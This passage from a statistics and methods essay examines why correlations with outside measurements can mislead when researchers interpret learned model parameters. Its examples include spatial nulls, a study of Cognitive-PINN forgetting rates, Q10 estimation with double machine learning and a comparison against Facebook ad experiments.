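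Many researchers use a permutation test because it needs no formula for the threshold. The test randomly reassigns the sensitivities among the shops, and the p-value is the share of shuffled correlations at least as strong as the real one. The test is valid only if, without a real relation, every reassignment would have been as likely as the actual arrangement. Near-copies violate this condition because shuffling scatters the five similar values of a cluster across the country. Scattered values rarely produce a correlation above 0.31, but intact clusters often do by chance.

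The analysts should therefore move whole clusters, assigning all five values from one cluster to the shops of another. Eight clusters allow 40,320 arrangements, which is enough for a test. Real entities seldom form such neat clusters, though. Their similarity usually declines gradually with distance, and the random comparison has to reproduce that pattern.

### Nations and their neighbors

Nations resemble their neighbors and distant nations that share their cultural ancestry. To measure how often this resemblance produces false positives, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, generated pairs of unrelated variables for 236 nations. An ordinary regression gave a significant relation in up to 77% of the simulated data sets when neighbors had very similar values, and in up to 36% when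 the similarity followed shared ancestry, which they estimated from the family tree of languages.

Common remedies did not solve the problem. In the simulations with similar neighbors, adjusting for latitude left the false positive rate above 50%. Comparing nations only within continents left it at 35%, because a nation still resembles its neighbors more than the rest of its continent. Adjusting for the average of the predictor within 2,000 kilometers reduced the rate to 6% but too often missed real correlations of 0.3. A model in which the similarity between two nations depends on their distance had a false positive rate of 23% and at least an 80% chance of detecting such a correlation. That model still gave false positives when the similarity came from ancestry, but a model based on the closeness of languages eliminated them.

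Published research rarely uses even the weak remedies. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited articles. Of those on economic development, 42% had at least one analysis with some control of this kind, compared with 8% of those on cultural values. They also reanalyzed twelve published correlations using their models of distance and language, and six were no longer distinguishable from zero. They mostly reanalyzed the simplest version of each result, so some of the original claims may survive a fuller analysis.

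The study started a dispute over whether such controls should be the default. *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* replies to critics that the usual methods failed in the simulations, whether or not anyone has a better one. The simulations also support the advice in its title, because controlling for distance did not remove similarity that came from ancestry. The juice chain would need to know whether its shops are alike because they share a neighborhood or for another reason, such as having opened in the same year with the same layout.

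### Noise in place of history

Persistence studies in economics relate present-day incomes or attitudes to what happened in the same places long ago, such as the slave trade. Their t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) often exceed 4, when about 2 is normally enough for statistical significance. When Kelly adjusted 25 of these studies for broad geographical trends in *Understanding Persistence*, the effects typically shrank by more than half.

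Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, examined how similarity between neighboring places affects statistical significance. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated values that varied across the map about as smoothly as real data. The t-statistic for the relationship between the two values exceeded 2 in 38% of the simulations and 4 in 8%. The threshold for significance at a true 5% level was 4.4.

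They used the same kind of noise to test published results. After removing broad trends from the historical variable, they estimated how similarity fades with the distance h between two places, using the curve e^(−h/θ), where a larger θ means similarity extends farther. They then replaced the historical variable with random values that follow the estimated curve and reran the published regression many times. The random values have no connection with modern incomes, so they should be significant in about 5% of the runs. They were significant in more than 10% for 21 of the 24 studies that allowed this test, and in 58.5% for one of them.

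When Conley and Kelly corrected for both trends and similarity, only 2 of 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level. In one study, the slope within every large region had the opposite sign to the slope for the whole sample. The juice chain could have the same problem if sensitivity rises with the number of rivals across the country but falls within every city.

### Rotating a brain map

A brain map gives a value for each place on the brain's surface, such as the activity of a gene or the thickness of the cortex. Neuroscientists correlate these maps to find out which features belong together. For unrelated maps that aren't smooth, the variance of the correlation across N regions is 1/N, so with 400 regions a typical chance correlation is about 0.05. But real maps are smooth. According to NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for a software package, they carry only about as much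 information as 10 independent regions, whether researchers divide the brain into 70 regions or 400. A typical chance correlation is then about 0.3, and a permutation test that shuffles the regions freely has a false positive rate of 60% to 70%.

The spin test keeps neighboring places together by projecting the map onto a sphere, rotating the sphere by a random angle and projecting the map back. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the test had a false-positive rate of 5%, as intended, for maps generated on a sphere, but a higher rate for smooth maps generated on a folded brain surface. Projecting the folds onto a sphere distorts the distances between places. In their simulations, discarding the 77.5% of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back to 5%. But the remaining rotations may resemble the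 original map too closely, which would make real relations harder to detect.

Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed an alternative called eigenstrapping in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*. It splits a map into patterns from coarse to fine, randomly rotates the patterns within each scale and adds them back together. They compared it with other methods on 7,000 pairs of maps that were unrelated on average. Eigenstrapping's false positive rate stayed between 2.1% and 5.6%, while the rate reached 12.3% for the spin test and 36.3% for BrainSMASH, which shuffles a map's values and then smooths them.

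The choice of null method can decide whether a correlation is significant. For the correlation between the main pattern of gene activity and a map of cognitive functions, BrainSMASH gave a p-value of 0.008, the spin test 0.062 and eigenstrapping 0.39. Nobody knows the right answer for real brains, so the case for eigenstrapping's higher value rests on the simulations its developers ran. In NiSpace's benchmark, several nulls of this kind gave too many false positives when a map had no spatial structure. Researchers should therefore test a null on artificial variables that resemble their own data before they trust its p-values.

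### Twenty variables and one hit

The analysts may have tried other variables before they found the rivals. If they test 20 unrelated variables at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each variable lowers this chance to about 5%, but only if the individual p-values are correct.

Neuroscientists compare a brain map with the activity of thousands of genes and look for categories, such as genes involved in learning, that match it especially well. The usual method compares each category with random sets of genes. In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) applied this method to 10,000 maps made of random numbers. When they also scrambled the gene data, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the maps. With real human gene data,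 the average was 1.0%, and the worst category was significant for 25% of the maps.

Genes in the same category are often active in the same places, so if one happens to match a random brain map, many of the others do too. This is much rarer in a random set of genes. The categories with the most false positives were also those that published studies reported most often. Fulcher and colleagues recommend randomizing the brain map instead of the genes.

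The chain's 20 variables might include rents, incomes and population density, which tend to rise together toward the city center. If one of them matches the sensitivities by chance, several probably will, and the analysts may mistake this for independent confirmation. A safer test repeatedly moves whole clusters of shops, records the strongest of the 20 correlations each time, and compares the strongest real correlation with those recorded.

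### Five controls in order

The cheapest controls should come first, because a failure there makes the others unnecessary.

1. *An independent source.* The analysts take the rival counts from a business register and confirm that neither the counts nor a close substitute, such as the postcode, helped to produce the sensitivities.
2. *A simple baseline.* They correlate the rival counts with each shop's average sales. If the agreement is as strong as with the learned sensitivities, it does not support the formula. The forgetting rates of Kostanian and Beklaryan correlated with topic difficulty at 0.83 and failed this control.
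3. *A partial correlation.* They hold the obvious confounder constant, in this case shop size, and measure it as accurately as they can.
4. *A null that preserves structure.* They move whole clusters or generate artificial rival counts that are as similar among neighboring shops as the real ones.
5. *A variable that the parameter should not track.* Pharmacies crowd into city centers much as supermarkets do, but they don't compete for juice customers. If the sensitivities correlate equally well with the number of pharmacies, the analysts have probably found a difference between city centers and suburbs.

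For the last control, the analysts need to test the difference between the two correlations. A significant correlation of 0.75 with supermarkets and an insignificant one of 0.65 with pharmacies would provide almost no evidence that the two differ, especially with eight clusters. The contrast was much larger in PECAN, whose loss flux closely followed precipitation but not evapotranspiration.

### When there is nothing else to compare with

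Researchers who rely on agreement with outside measurements can reply that they have no alternative. In a recovery test, they choose the true values themselves, and agreement between random seeds or halves of the data shows only that the results are consistent. When no ground truth exists, an outside measurement is the only evidence that does not come from the model or its training data.

This is a good reason to look for external variables, but how strongly a match supports a label depends on how likely the match would be if the label were wrong. Suppose the analysts think s is equally likely to measure price sensitivity or shop size. They expect a significant correlation with the number of rivals in 80% of cases if s measures price sensitivity and in 70% if it measures size, because small shops tend to have more rivals nearby. Finding the correlation raises the probability that s measures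 price sensitivity from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose a correlation would pass all five controls in 50% of cases if the label is right and 5% if it is wrong. Passing them would raise the probability from 50% to 91%, even though a correct label would fail half the time.

A failed comparison can also be weak evidence. Noise in the learned values shrinks the observed correlation to the true correlation times the square root of their reliability. At the 13% reliability in the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.22, too weak to be significant even with 40 independent shops. Smoothness also makes detection harder. Koussis and colleagues found that eigenstrapping often missed real correlations between very smooth maps. Conley and Kelly likewise conclude that the effects in the persistence studies that lost their significance may be large or trivial, and that the available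 data are not enough to tell which.

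## A tested case: learned forgetting rates in student data

Kostanian and Beklaryan applied nearly all of these checks to one model, Cognitive-PINN, which learns a forgetting rate for each school topic from pupils' answers. The learned rates differed between topics and correlated with the topics' difficulty at 0.83, with almost no change from seed to seed. However, further tests showed that the rates largely reflect how often pupils get a topic wrong, and that most of the correlation appears even when simulated pupils forget every topic equally fast.

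### Gain from practice minus decay

The model describes a pupil's mastery of a topic as a number k between 0 (none) and 1 (full), which changes at the rate

dk/dt = a × (1 − k) − Λ × k

Here, a is the effect of current practice and Λ is the topic's forgetting rate. The factor 1 − k makes practice less effective as mastery approaches 1. Without practice, a is 0 and mastery decays exponentially.

Practice on one topic can also help with another, so the effect on topic i adds up contributions from every topic j:

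a_i = Σ_j A_ij × (1 − e^(−α_j × p_j))

The intensity of practice on topic j is p_j. The gain α_j determines how quickly additional practice stops helping, and the transfer weight A_ij determines how much topic i improves with practice on topic j, where i and j can be the same topic.

Nobody observes mastery directly, because the records contain only right and wrong answers. The model gives the probability of a right answer as

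1 / (1 + e^(−(β × (k − ½) − δ)))

where β measures how strongly answers depend on mastery and δ is the difficulty of the topic's questions. Training adjusts all these parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

If a pupil practices at a constant pace, mastery settles at the level where gain and decay cancel out:

k* = a / (a + Λ)

With a = 0.3, for example, a forgetting rate of 0.1 gives a mastery of 0.75, and a rate of 0.3 gives 0.5. If β is 4 and δ is 0, the pupil answers 73% of the questions correctly at a mastery of 0.75 and 50% at 0.5. Training can therefore fit a topic with many wrong answers by raising Λ, even if the records contain no information about what pupils remember after a break.

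Training could also raise the difficulty, δ. A forgetting rate of 0.1 with a difficulty of 1 also gives 50% correct answers. In a follow-up manuscript, Kostanian and Beklaryan report that the two parameters cannot be separated using answers from such a steady state. How training divides a topic's errors between forgetting and difficulty then depends on the starting values and penalties rather than on the pupils.

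### What rest and varied practice reveal

Kostanian and Beklaryan prove that, for two topics, all eight parameters of the mastery equations have unique values if the practice schedule includes a period of rest and, for each topic, a period in which pupils practice only that topic at varying intensity. They calculate the parameters one after another, as in this invented example with fractions and percentages.

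During ten days without practice, a pupil's mastery of fractions falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Only decay can have caused this, so

Λ = ln(0.80 / 0.60) / 10 ≈ 0.029 per day

The same period gives the forgetting rate for percentages.

The pupil then practices only fractions. With Λ known, the effect of practice follows from the observed change in mastery:

g = (dk/dt + Λ × k) / (1 − k) = A × (1 − e^(−α × p))

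Suppose g is 0.10 at an intensity of 1. A transfer weight A of 0.2 with a gain α of 0.69 would produce this value, and so would a transfer weight of 0.4 with a gain of 0.29. Doubling the intensity distinguishes the two pairs, because g rises to 0.15 if the gain is 0.69 and to 0.175 if it is 0.29. The proof shows that the ratio of g at the higher intensity to g at the lower one falls as α grows, so each ratio corresponds to exactly one gain.

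Any improvement in percentages during this period must come from practicing fractions, so it determines the transfer weight between the two topics. A period of practicing only percentages gives the remaining parameters. Seven well-placed measurements are enough to determine all the parameters.

The theorem assumes that someone observes mastery itself, continuously and without error. It shows only that such a schedule is sufficient, so other schedules may also work. Uniqueness remains a conjecture for more than two topics.

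### Exact recovery without noise, breakdown above 2%

On simulated data without noise, the formulas recovered the parameters to a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁵, the limit of the computer's precision. Kostanian and Beklaryan then added errors to the measured mastery, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Size of the added errors | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the parameters | 0% | 11% | 18% | 75% | 3,420% | 3,040% |

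The sudden breakdown comes from the step that calculates the gain. When the intensity doubles, the ratio of the two values of g is 1 + e^(−α), which must lie between 1 and 2. A true ratio of 1.8 implies a gain of 0.22. If noise raises the measured ratio to 1.9, the calculated gain drops to 0.11. Above 2, no positive gain fits.

Short rest periods cause a similar problem for the forgetting rate. The proof limits its error to

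4 × ε / (length of the rest × lowest mastery)

where ε is the size of the measurement errors. For the fractions example with errors of 0.01, the limit is about 0.007 per day after ten days of rest, or a quarter of the forgetting rate. If the pupil had rested for only an hour, mastery would still be about 0.80 and the limit would be about 1.2 per day, roughly forty times the rate.

A single right or wrong answer is a much noisier measurement than any in the table, but a suitable schedule and many pupils can at least partly make up for this. In simulated groups with five topics and the schedule that the theorem requires, ordinary training found exactly the planted links between topics. The trained model predicted answers with a score of 0.717, where chance is 0.5 and the best possible score was 0.720. This is good evidence that the method can find which topics affect each other, but less direct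 evidence about the forgetting rates.

### A correlation of 0.83 on real records

The real records come from Junyi Academy, an e-learning platform that opened in 2012 using open-source code from Khan Academy, according to EduData's *Junyi*. The data set originated in Chang, Hsu and Chen's *Modeling Exercise Relationships in E-Learning*, a study of how exercises relate to one another. Kostanian and Beklaryan sampled 25,000 pupils, grouped the exercises into 39 topics and trained their model on 17,500 of the pupils with five different seeds.

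These records are very different from the schedule in the theorem. Almost 97% of the gaps between answers are shorter than an hour, so there is little rest. The model also represents every answer as a burst of practice at the same intensity. According to the follow-up manuscript, no amount of such data can determine the gains.

The main analysis also measures time in answers instead of days, so a ten-second pause and a summer holiday both count as one step. The "forgetting rate" is therefore a rate per answer, and it would be hard to interpret as forgetting over days or weeks even if it were unique.

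The learned rates nevertheless had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty. After adjustment for the number of answers per topic, the correlation was still 0.78. Both figures varied by about 0.01 between seeds.

But "difficulty" here is the share of wrong answers in the same logs. Solving the steady-state formula for the forgetting rate gives

Λ = a × (1 − k*) / k*

If practice were equally effective for every topic and β and δ were the same throughout, topics with more errors would always have higher forgetting rates, and the rank correlation would be 1. Kostanian and Beklaryan call the strength of their result "close to an algebraic consequence" of this formula, but elsewhere in the paper they describe difficulty as independently measured.

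Kostanian and Beklaryan point out that researchers in this field typically defend a learned parameter by correlating it with an outside reference, such as the difficulty of a skill. But an error rate is weak evidence of forgetting, because pupils can get questions wrong on topics they never learned.

### Four controls

Kostanian and Beklaryan first shuffled the order of each pupil's answers and retrained the model. Shuffling keeps the number of right and wrong answers for each topic but destroys any trace of pupils doing worse after a break. The correlation between the learned forgetting rates and difficulty was 0.829 after shuffling, compared with 0.845 for the same run in the original order. So the correlation did not depend on when pupils answered, although it should have if it came from forgetting.

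They also fitted Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to the records. In its standard version, a pupil who has learned a skill never forgets it. The chance of a slip still correlated with difficulty at 0.795, and the chance of a lucky guess at −0.699. A correlation of about 0.8 with difficulty is therefore not evidence for a model of forgetting.

For the other two controls, the researchers needed a better reference than difficulty, so they estimated from the records how steeply accuracy falls over time in each topic. They retrained their model with the real time between answers and compared its forgetting rates with these slopes. The correlation was 0.49, while the correlation with difficulty was still 0.79. When they removed the real times again, the correlation with the slopes was 0.504.

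Kostanian and Beklaryan call this last comparison decisive. The model does just as well when its input doesn't distinguish a minute from a month, so its correlation of 0.49 with measured forgetting could easily be mistaken for moderate success. The correlation may arise because accuracy falls faster in difficult topics, in which case any parameter that tracks difficulty would correlate with the slopes. A partial correlation that holds difficulty constant could test this.

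The small differences between these results mean very little, because most of the controls used only one training run and there are only 39 topics. The researchers resampled the topics and estimated a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.93 for the original correlation. The controls show that the correlation remained when it should have disappeared, but not whether shuffling lowered it slightly.

### Why the model missed the forgetting

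Pupils in these records seem to forget. Topic-adjusted accuracy falls from 75.1% when the gap is shorter than an hour to 58.9% when it is longer than thirty days. Some of this drop may have other causes, since pupils who stay away for a month may differ from those who practice every day. But the pattern is clear enough that a model of forgetting should have been able to use it.

Only 2.4% of the answers follow a gap of a day or more, so they have little effect on training. As a rough calculation, if the model predicts 75.1% when the true probability is 58.9%, the loss for that answer rises by about 0.063 on average. Even if this happened for every answer after such a gap, the average loss over the whole data set would rise by only 0.0015. Predicting 75% for a topic where pupils get 65% right raises the loss by about 0.025 on every answer in that topic, roughly sixteen times as much. Training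 can therefore reduce the loss much more by using Λ for error rates than for forgetting.

More records of the same kind would not change these proportions. A researcher could give more weight to answers given after long gaps, but the model would still have to separate forgetting from question difficulty.

### One forgetting rate for every topic

Kostanian and Beklaryan also trained a version in which all 39 topics share a single forgetting rate. It predicted the answers equally well, so separate rates were not needed for accurate predictions. In this version, the difficulty parameters δ accounted for the differences in error rates.

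Pupils may still forget some topics faster than others. Long gaps are so rare in the records that even large differences in forgetting would hardly affect the overall accuracy. But the result means the model's accuracy can't justify its 39 separate rates.

It also makes the agreement between seeds harder to interpret. The forgetting rates followed difficulty about equally closely with every seed, but this doesn't show that the data determine them, because the model could have explained the same error rates with δ. The runs probably agree because all five used the same training procedure. If Λ and δ start at similar values in every run, training will adjust both in response to a topic's errors and divide the errors between them in much the same way each time. The runs could therefore agree even if different starting values would have given other rates.

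### Replaying the schedule with identical rates

The strongest evidence comes from a null control, in which Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated students' answers using the same true forgetting rate for every topic. Each simulated student answered questions on the same topics in the same order as a real student. The researchers then trained the model on the simulated answers.

The true forgetting rates in this simulation are all the same, so any differences between the learned rates are fitting artifacts. The learned rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.69 to 0.72. Someone who saw only this correlation could have wrongly concluded that pupils forget difficult topics faster.

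The replay tests more than the shuffle because it keeps the timing of practice and removes only the differences in forgetting. But it takes its other parameters, including the transfer weights and difficulties, from the model's fit to the real data. If these values are wrong, the simulated pupils may differ from real ones in ways that make the artifact larger or smaller.

It also leaves part of the original correlation of 0.83 unexplained. The rest could come from real differences in forgetting, from features of the real pupils that the simulation lacks, or from chance. The interval runs from 0.63 to 0.93, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.83 is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

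### Can the controls recognize real forgetting?

Kostanian and Beklaryan ran a positive control, in which simulated pupils really do forget some topics faster than others. They needed it because a set of controls that rejects every result would also have rejected this one. Useful controls should give a different result for these simulated pupils than for an artifact.

With the parameter values the researchers had originally planned, forgetting was not visible enough in the answers, and the controls were uninformative. The researchers then chose values that made forgetting visible. The controls could distinguish real differences in forgetting from difficulty only with these new values.

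In the simulation, the baseline control, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, produced an estimate of initial knowledge that correlated with difficulty at −0.94 but with the true forgetting rates at only −0.27. Its slip and guess probabilities correlated with the true rates at 0.29 and 0.14, respectively. The separation was not perfect, however, since the probability of learning at each attempt correlated with the true rates at −0.59.

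Cognitive-PINN's own rates correlated with difficulty at 0.98 or more in these simulations. The correlation is high whether or not topics differ in forgetting, so it is nearly useless for telling the two situations apart.

The researchers report choosing the second set of values because the controls were sensitive there. The controls may be less sensitive on the real records, where answers after long gaps are rare and forgetting may be as hard to detect as in the first simulation. If so, the correlation could survive shuffling even if the learned rates contained a little real information about forgetting. The controls are strong evidence that the correlation of 0.83 does not support the label "forgetting rate", but weaker evidence that the rates contain no information about forgetting.

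### The theorem and the cheap controls

The study partly supports both sides of the dispute about uniqueness. The shuffle and the baseline revealed the problem without requiring a proof. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend both as the minimum for anyone who wants to interpret a learned parameter.

The mathematical analysis is more useful for explaining the failure. The steady-state formula shows why a forgetting rate can absorb errors, an example of what Doroudi and Brunskill call semantic model degeneracy. The theorem doesn't predict the failure, because it applies when mastery is observed continuously, and the records contain only single answers. Kostanian and Beklaryan call the link an analogy, though they sometimes make the stronger claim that there is a sharp boundary between data that reveal the parameters and data that don't.

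A simpler possibility is that the equations describe real pupils badly. Cognitive-PINN scored 0.607 on another set of school records, ASSISTments 2017, compared with 0.627 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and 0.697 for a standard neural network. The researchers regard the lower score as a trade-off for interpretable parameters. But a wrong equation could also produce misleading forgetting rates, and a schedule with long breaks would not correct the equation.

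The learned transfer weights also did poorly at identifying links between topics. On the real records, they scored 0.570 against an expert's chart of prerequisites, where 0.5 is chance, and the score ranged from 0.534 to 0.609 across seeds. The same method had found every link in the simulated groups. All the results on real forgetting rates come from one data set and one split of its pupils into training and test groups.

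A better score can also hide a failure of this kind. An early version of the model Kadir tested on the ASSISTments 2017 records did not use a pupil's past answers to update its estimate of mastery. Correcting this raised the overall score from 0.539 to 0.586, but the model's memory mechanism did not help. If Kadir had compared only the early and final versions, the improvement could have been mistaken for evidence that the mechanism worked.

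### A course that could reveal forgetting

The theorem specifies which observations would determine the parameters, so Kostanian and Beklaryan use it to recommend how to collect better data. They advise that a course include real breaks, and blocks in which pupils practice a single topic at intensities that differ by at least a factor of two. They also advise against testing pupils only when they know almost nothing or almost everything, because small errors in measured mastery then have large effects on the estimates.

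A school could, for instance, have pupils do ten fraction exercises a day for one week and twenty a day for the next, then give them a test after two weeks without fractions. If different classes took the break at different times, the school could also separate forgetting from the difficulty of the test, because pupils who had just practiced would answer the same questions as pupils who had not practiced for two weeks. Kostanian and Beklaryan propose trying scheduled breaks and practice blocks of this kind in a live course but have not yet done so.

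## When a learned parameter may be called a causal estimate

Kostanian and Beklaryan propose a course that would change the timing of pupils' practice and record the results, whereas the Junyi records only show what happened when pupils chose their own breaks. This difference matters because a parameter is a causal estimate only if it gives the result of an intervention in the world, such as a price cut in South Street. Researchers also call a parameter causal if changing it changes the model's output, but that alone does not make it a causal estimate.

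### An experiment on the model

The juice chain's analysts can test the first sense by lowering South Street's value of s from 2 to 1 while keeping the price at €2. The forecast rises from 100 bottles to 200. This result is exact and repeatable, but it follows directly from the formula and would be the same if s only measured the shop's size. Likewise, changing the capacity of the soil store in the NonSense river model would change the predicted flow, although water does not move through British soils in the order the model uses.

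Changing an input instead of a parameter is still an experiment on the model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows how misleading this can be with a model that predicts diabetes from two measurements, G and C, where G depends on both C and the disease. Suppose G is blood sugar and C is the sugar in a recent meal. High blood sugar is weaker evidence of diabetes after a sugary meal, so a good model lowers the predicted risk when C rises and G stays the same. Shapley values, a common score for how much each input contributes to a prediction, therefore show high C reducing the predicted risk. This describes the model correctly, but it doesn't mean that eating sugar helps prevent diabetes.

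Some researchers state which sense they mean. *φ-Table* (2025) presents a method that summarizes a trained model as a table of coefficients with error margins. The paper warns that these numbers describe the model's fitted response and do not estimate causal effects, policy effects or the process behind the real outcome. *GeoID-PINN* gives a similar warning about its Louisiana matrix.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

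Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should match each claim to one of the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. They write about language models, but the levels also apply to the juice chain.

A claim of *association* is about what occurs together. An example is the claim that South Street sells more juice in weeks when the price is lower, which sales records are enough to support.

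A claim about an *intervention* concerns what would happen if the chain set the price itself. The direct way to support such a claim is an experiment in which the chain chooses each week's price at random. South Street's manager used to cut prices before street festivals. Under random pricing, the festivals will fall in low-price and high-price weeks about equally often, so they cannot explain a difference in average sales.

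A *counterfactual* claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Even a perfect experiment may not settle such a claim. Suppose the chain gives coupons to 100 randomly chosen customers and 60 of them buy juice, compared with 50 of 100 customers without a coupon. If chance played no part, the coupon raised purchases by 10 per hundred customers. It may have persuaded 10 people and put nobody off, or persuaded 50 and put off 40. Of the 60 buyers with coupons, anywhere from 10 to 50 would not have bought juice without one, and the experiment does not show which ones.

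Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one, mainly because an association can have several causal explanations. Low prices may increase sales, or festivals may cause both the low prices and the high sales. An intervention distinguishes these explanations because the chain sets the price independently of festivals.

The difference matters in practice because an association can disappear when circumstances change. If managers stop cutting prices before festivals, a forecast that relied on the old pattern will fail. Joshi and colleagues see this as a reason why findings about language models often don't hold for untested prompts. Some researchers answer that success on well-chosen test tasks is enough, but Joshi and colleagues reply that it supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would fit the test results and fail elsewhere.

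This is a strong case against drawing causal conclusions from associations alone. However, assumptions can sometimes take the place of an experiment. If the chain knows everything that influenced both its prices and its sales, it can estimate the effect of a price cut from old records by comparing weeks that were alike in those respects. The dispute is then about whether the assumptions are credible.

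### How a network can absorb part of Q10

Temperature sensitivity is a good test of this approach, because ecologists know a lot about what else affects respiration. As described at the start, the hybrid model of Cohrs and colleagues multiplies a base rate from a neural network by Q10^((T − Tref)/10). If the network also receives the temperature T, then for any positive number c

respiration = [base rate × c^((T − Tref)/10)] × (Q10/c)^((T − Tref)/10)

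The powers of c cancel, so the network can learn everything in the square brackets as its base rate, and training then returns Q10/c instead of Q10. For example, if the true Q10 is 1.5 and c is 1.2, training returns 1.25. If the true base rate is 2, then at ten degrees above the reference temperature the true values give 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the learned values give 2.4 × 1.25 = 3.

Both versions predict the same total response to warming. Someone who needs only that total can ignore the ambiguity, but a claim about Q10 alone has no basis.

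To measure the size of the problem, Cohrs and colleagues simulated respiration using a true Q10 of 1.5 and air temperatures recorded at Neustift in Austria. They fitted the model to 100 data sets of each size. When the network received temperature as an input, the average estimate of Q10 was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every size, which means the network had learned too low a base rate on warm days (c was about 0.7). More data hardly reduced the spread of the estimates.

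Algebraically, the estimates could have been any positive number, but the starting value, the network's design and the first steps of training kept them within a limited range. Cohrs and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake this range for a valid result.

### Why regularization gives a biased answer

Regularization discourages a network from learning complicated functions. Like the penalty on squared weights, it can force a single answer, but the simplest network may not be the right one.

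Cohrs and colleagues used dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random connections during training. Dropout brought the estimates closer to 1.5 when the network received the temperature. When the network did not receive the temperature, the data already determined Q10, and dropout made the estimates worse. With dropout, these estimates were much too high in small data sets and approached 1.5 only slowly as the data sets grew.

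An invented example shows how this can happen. On a winter day at the reference temperature, the base rate is 1. On a summer day 20 degrees warmer, it is 2 because the season itself makes the ecosystem more active. If the true Q10 is 1.5, respiration is 1 in winter and 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 in summer. If regularization lets the network's base rate rise only to 1.5, the model can still fit the summer value with a Q10 of about 1.73, because 1.5 × 1.73² ≈ 4.5. The estimated Q10 is then too high because it includes the part of the seasonal change missing from the network's base rate.

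### Double machine learning, step by step

Econometricians developed double machine learning to reduce this kind of bias. For respiration, the method starts from the logarithm of the formula, with a base rate that depends on the season but not on the temperature:

log(respiration) = log(base rate) + log(Q10) × (T − Tref)/10

It then takes four steps:

1. Train a model to predict log(respiration) from the season.
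2. Train another model to predict (T − Tref)/10 from the season.
3. On data that neither model has seen, subtract each prediction from the recorded value.
4. Fit a straight line to the remainders. Its slope is log(Q10).

Suppose a July night is 5 degrees warmer than usual for the date and respiration is 22% higher than usual. The remainders are 0.5 for temperature, in units of 10 degrees, and about 0.2 for log(respiration). The slope is 0.2/0.5, or about 0.4, so Q10 is e^0.4, or about 1.5.

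The method compares nights that are warm for their date with nights that are cool for theirs, which removes most of the season's effect. If the first model underestimates respiration throughout July, it does so on warm and cool nights alike, and the error largely cancels out of the slope. A large bias arises only if both models make related errors. The correction that Farrell and colleagues applied to the lending data uses the same principle and the same kind of data splitting.

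In the simulations, dropout hardly affected the estimates from double machine learning, which approached 1.5 more quickly than those from the ordinary hybrid model. But leaving the temperature out of the base rate, not double machine learning, resolved the original ambiguity. Leaving it out also worked for the ordinary model when Cohrs and colleagues trained that model without dropout.

Leaving the temperature out is an assumption about the ecosystem, and the researchers need others. They draw a causal diagram in which the season affects both temperature and respiration. For the real data they add the dryness of the air, because warmth dries the air and water affects respiration. They assign this indirect effect of temperature to the base rate, so their Q10 covers only the direct effect. Predicting how much more carbon dioxide a warmer valley would release requires the indirect effect as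 well.

Cohrs and colleagues applied the methods to nighttime measurements from 2003 to 2007, because when there is no photosynthesis, the carbon dioxide exchange comes only from respiration. Across 100 seeds, double machine learning gave an average Q10 of about 1.41 with both neural networks and random forests. The ordinary hybrid model gave about 1.32, but about 2.8 when its network received temperature as an input.

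An earlier analysis that also removed the effect of the season estimated Q10 at 1.41 ± 0.1. The agreement between the two analyses is good evidence against a Q10 of 2.8, but weaker evidence that 1.41 is the causal effect. Both used observations rather than an experiment that warmed the valley, so they could share a bias from a variable that neither recorded.

### A check against 663 advertising experiments

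Advertisers can measure an ad's effect by experiment, because an online platform can decide at random who may see the ad. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 such experiments on Facebook to test whether double machine learning finds the same effects without random assignment.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group that could see the ad or a control group that could not. The economists calculated the true effect from both groups. They then ignored the control group and compared test-group users who had seen the ad with similar test-group users who had not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. Deep neural networks adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics per user, including past activity and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond.

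They also tried matching, which compares users who had nearly the same predicted chance of seeing the ad. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased the number of users who took an action.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
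| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose 1,000 of the users who see an ad would buy the product anyway, each additional purchase earns €10, and the campaign costs €1,000. If the true lift is 5%, the campaign brings 50 more purchases and loses €500. An advertiser who believes the lift is 24% expects 240 more purchases and a profit of €1,400.

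In about four-fifths of cases, double machine learning improved on a plain comparison of users who had and had not seen the ad, but its estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one for 75% of the 1,673 effects. The networks that predicted users' actions did reasonably well, with a median score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, so their predictive performance again did not reveal that the estimates were wrong.

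Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook's automatic ad auction favors users who are likely to respond, many of whom would have bought the product anyway. The auction uses details that the platform does not normally store. Double machine learning reduces modeling errors with recorded variables, but it cannot adjust for a variable that was not recorded. In the Q10 simulations, by contrast, the season was the only confounder, and the models received it.

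The comparison covers one platform and only advertisers who chose to run experiments, so the method may do better elsewhere. But data on thousands of characteristics per user were not enough here. A juice chain that records only dates and weather would need a strong reason to believe that nothing else influenced both its prices and its sales.

### Reading every coefficient as an effect

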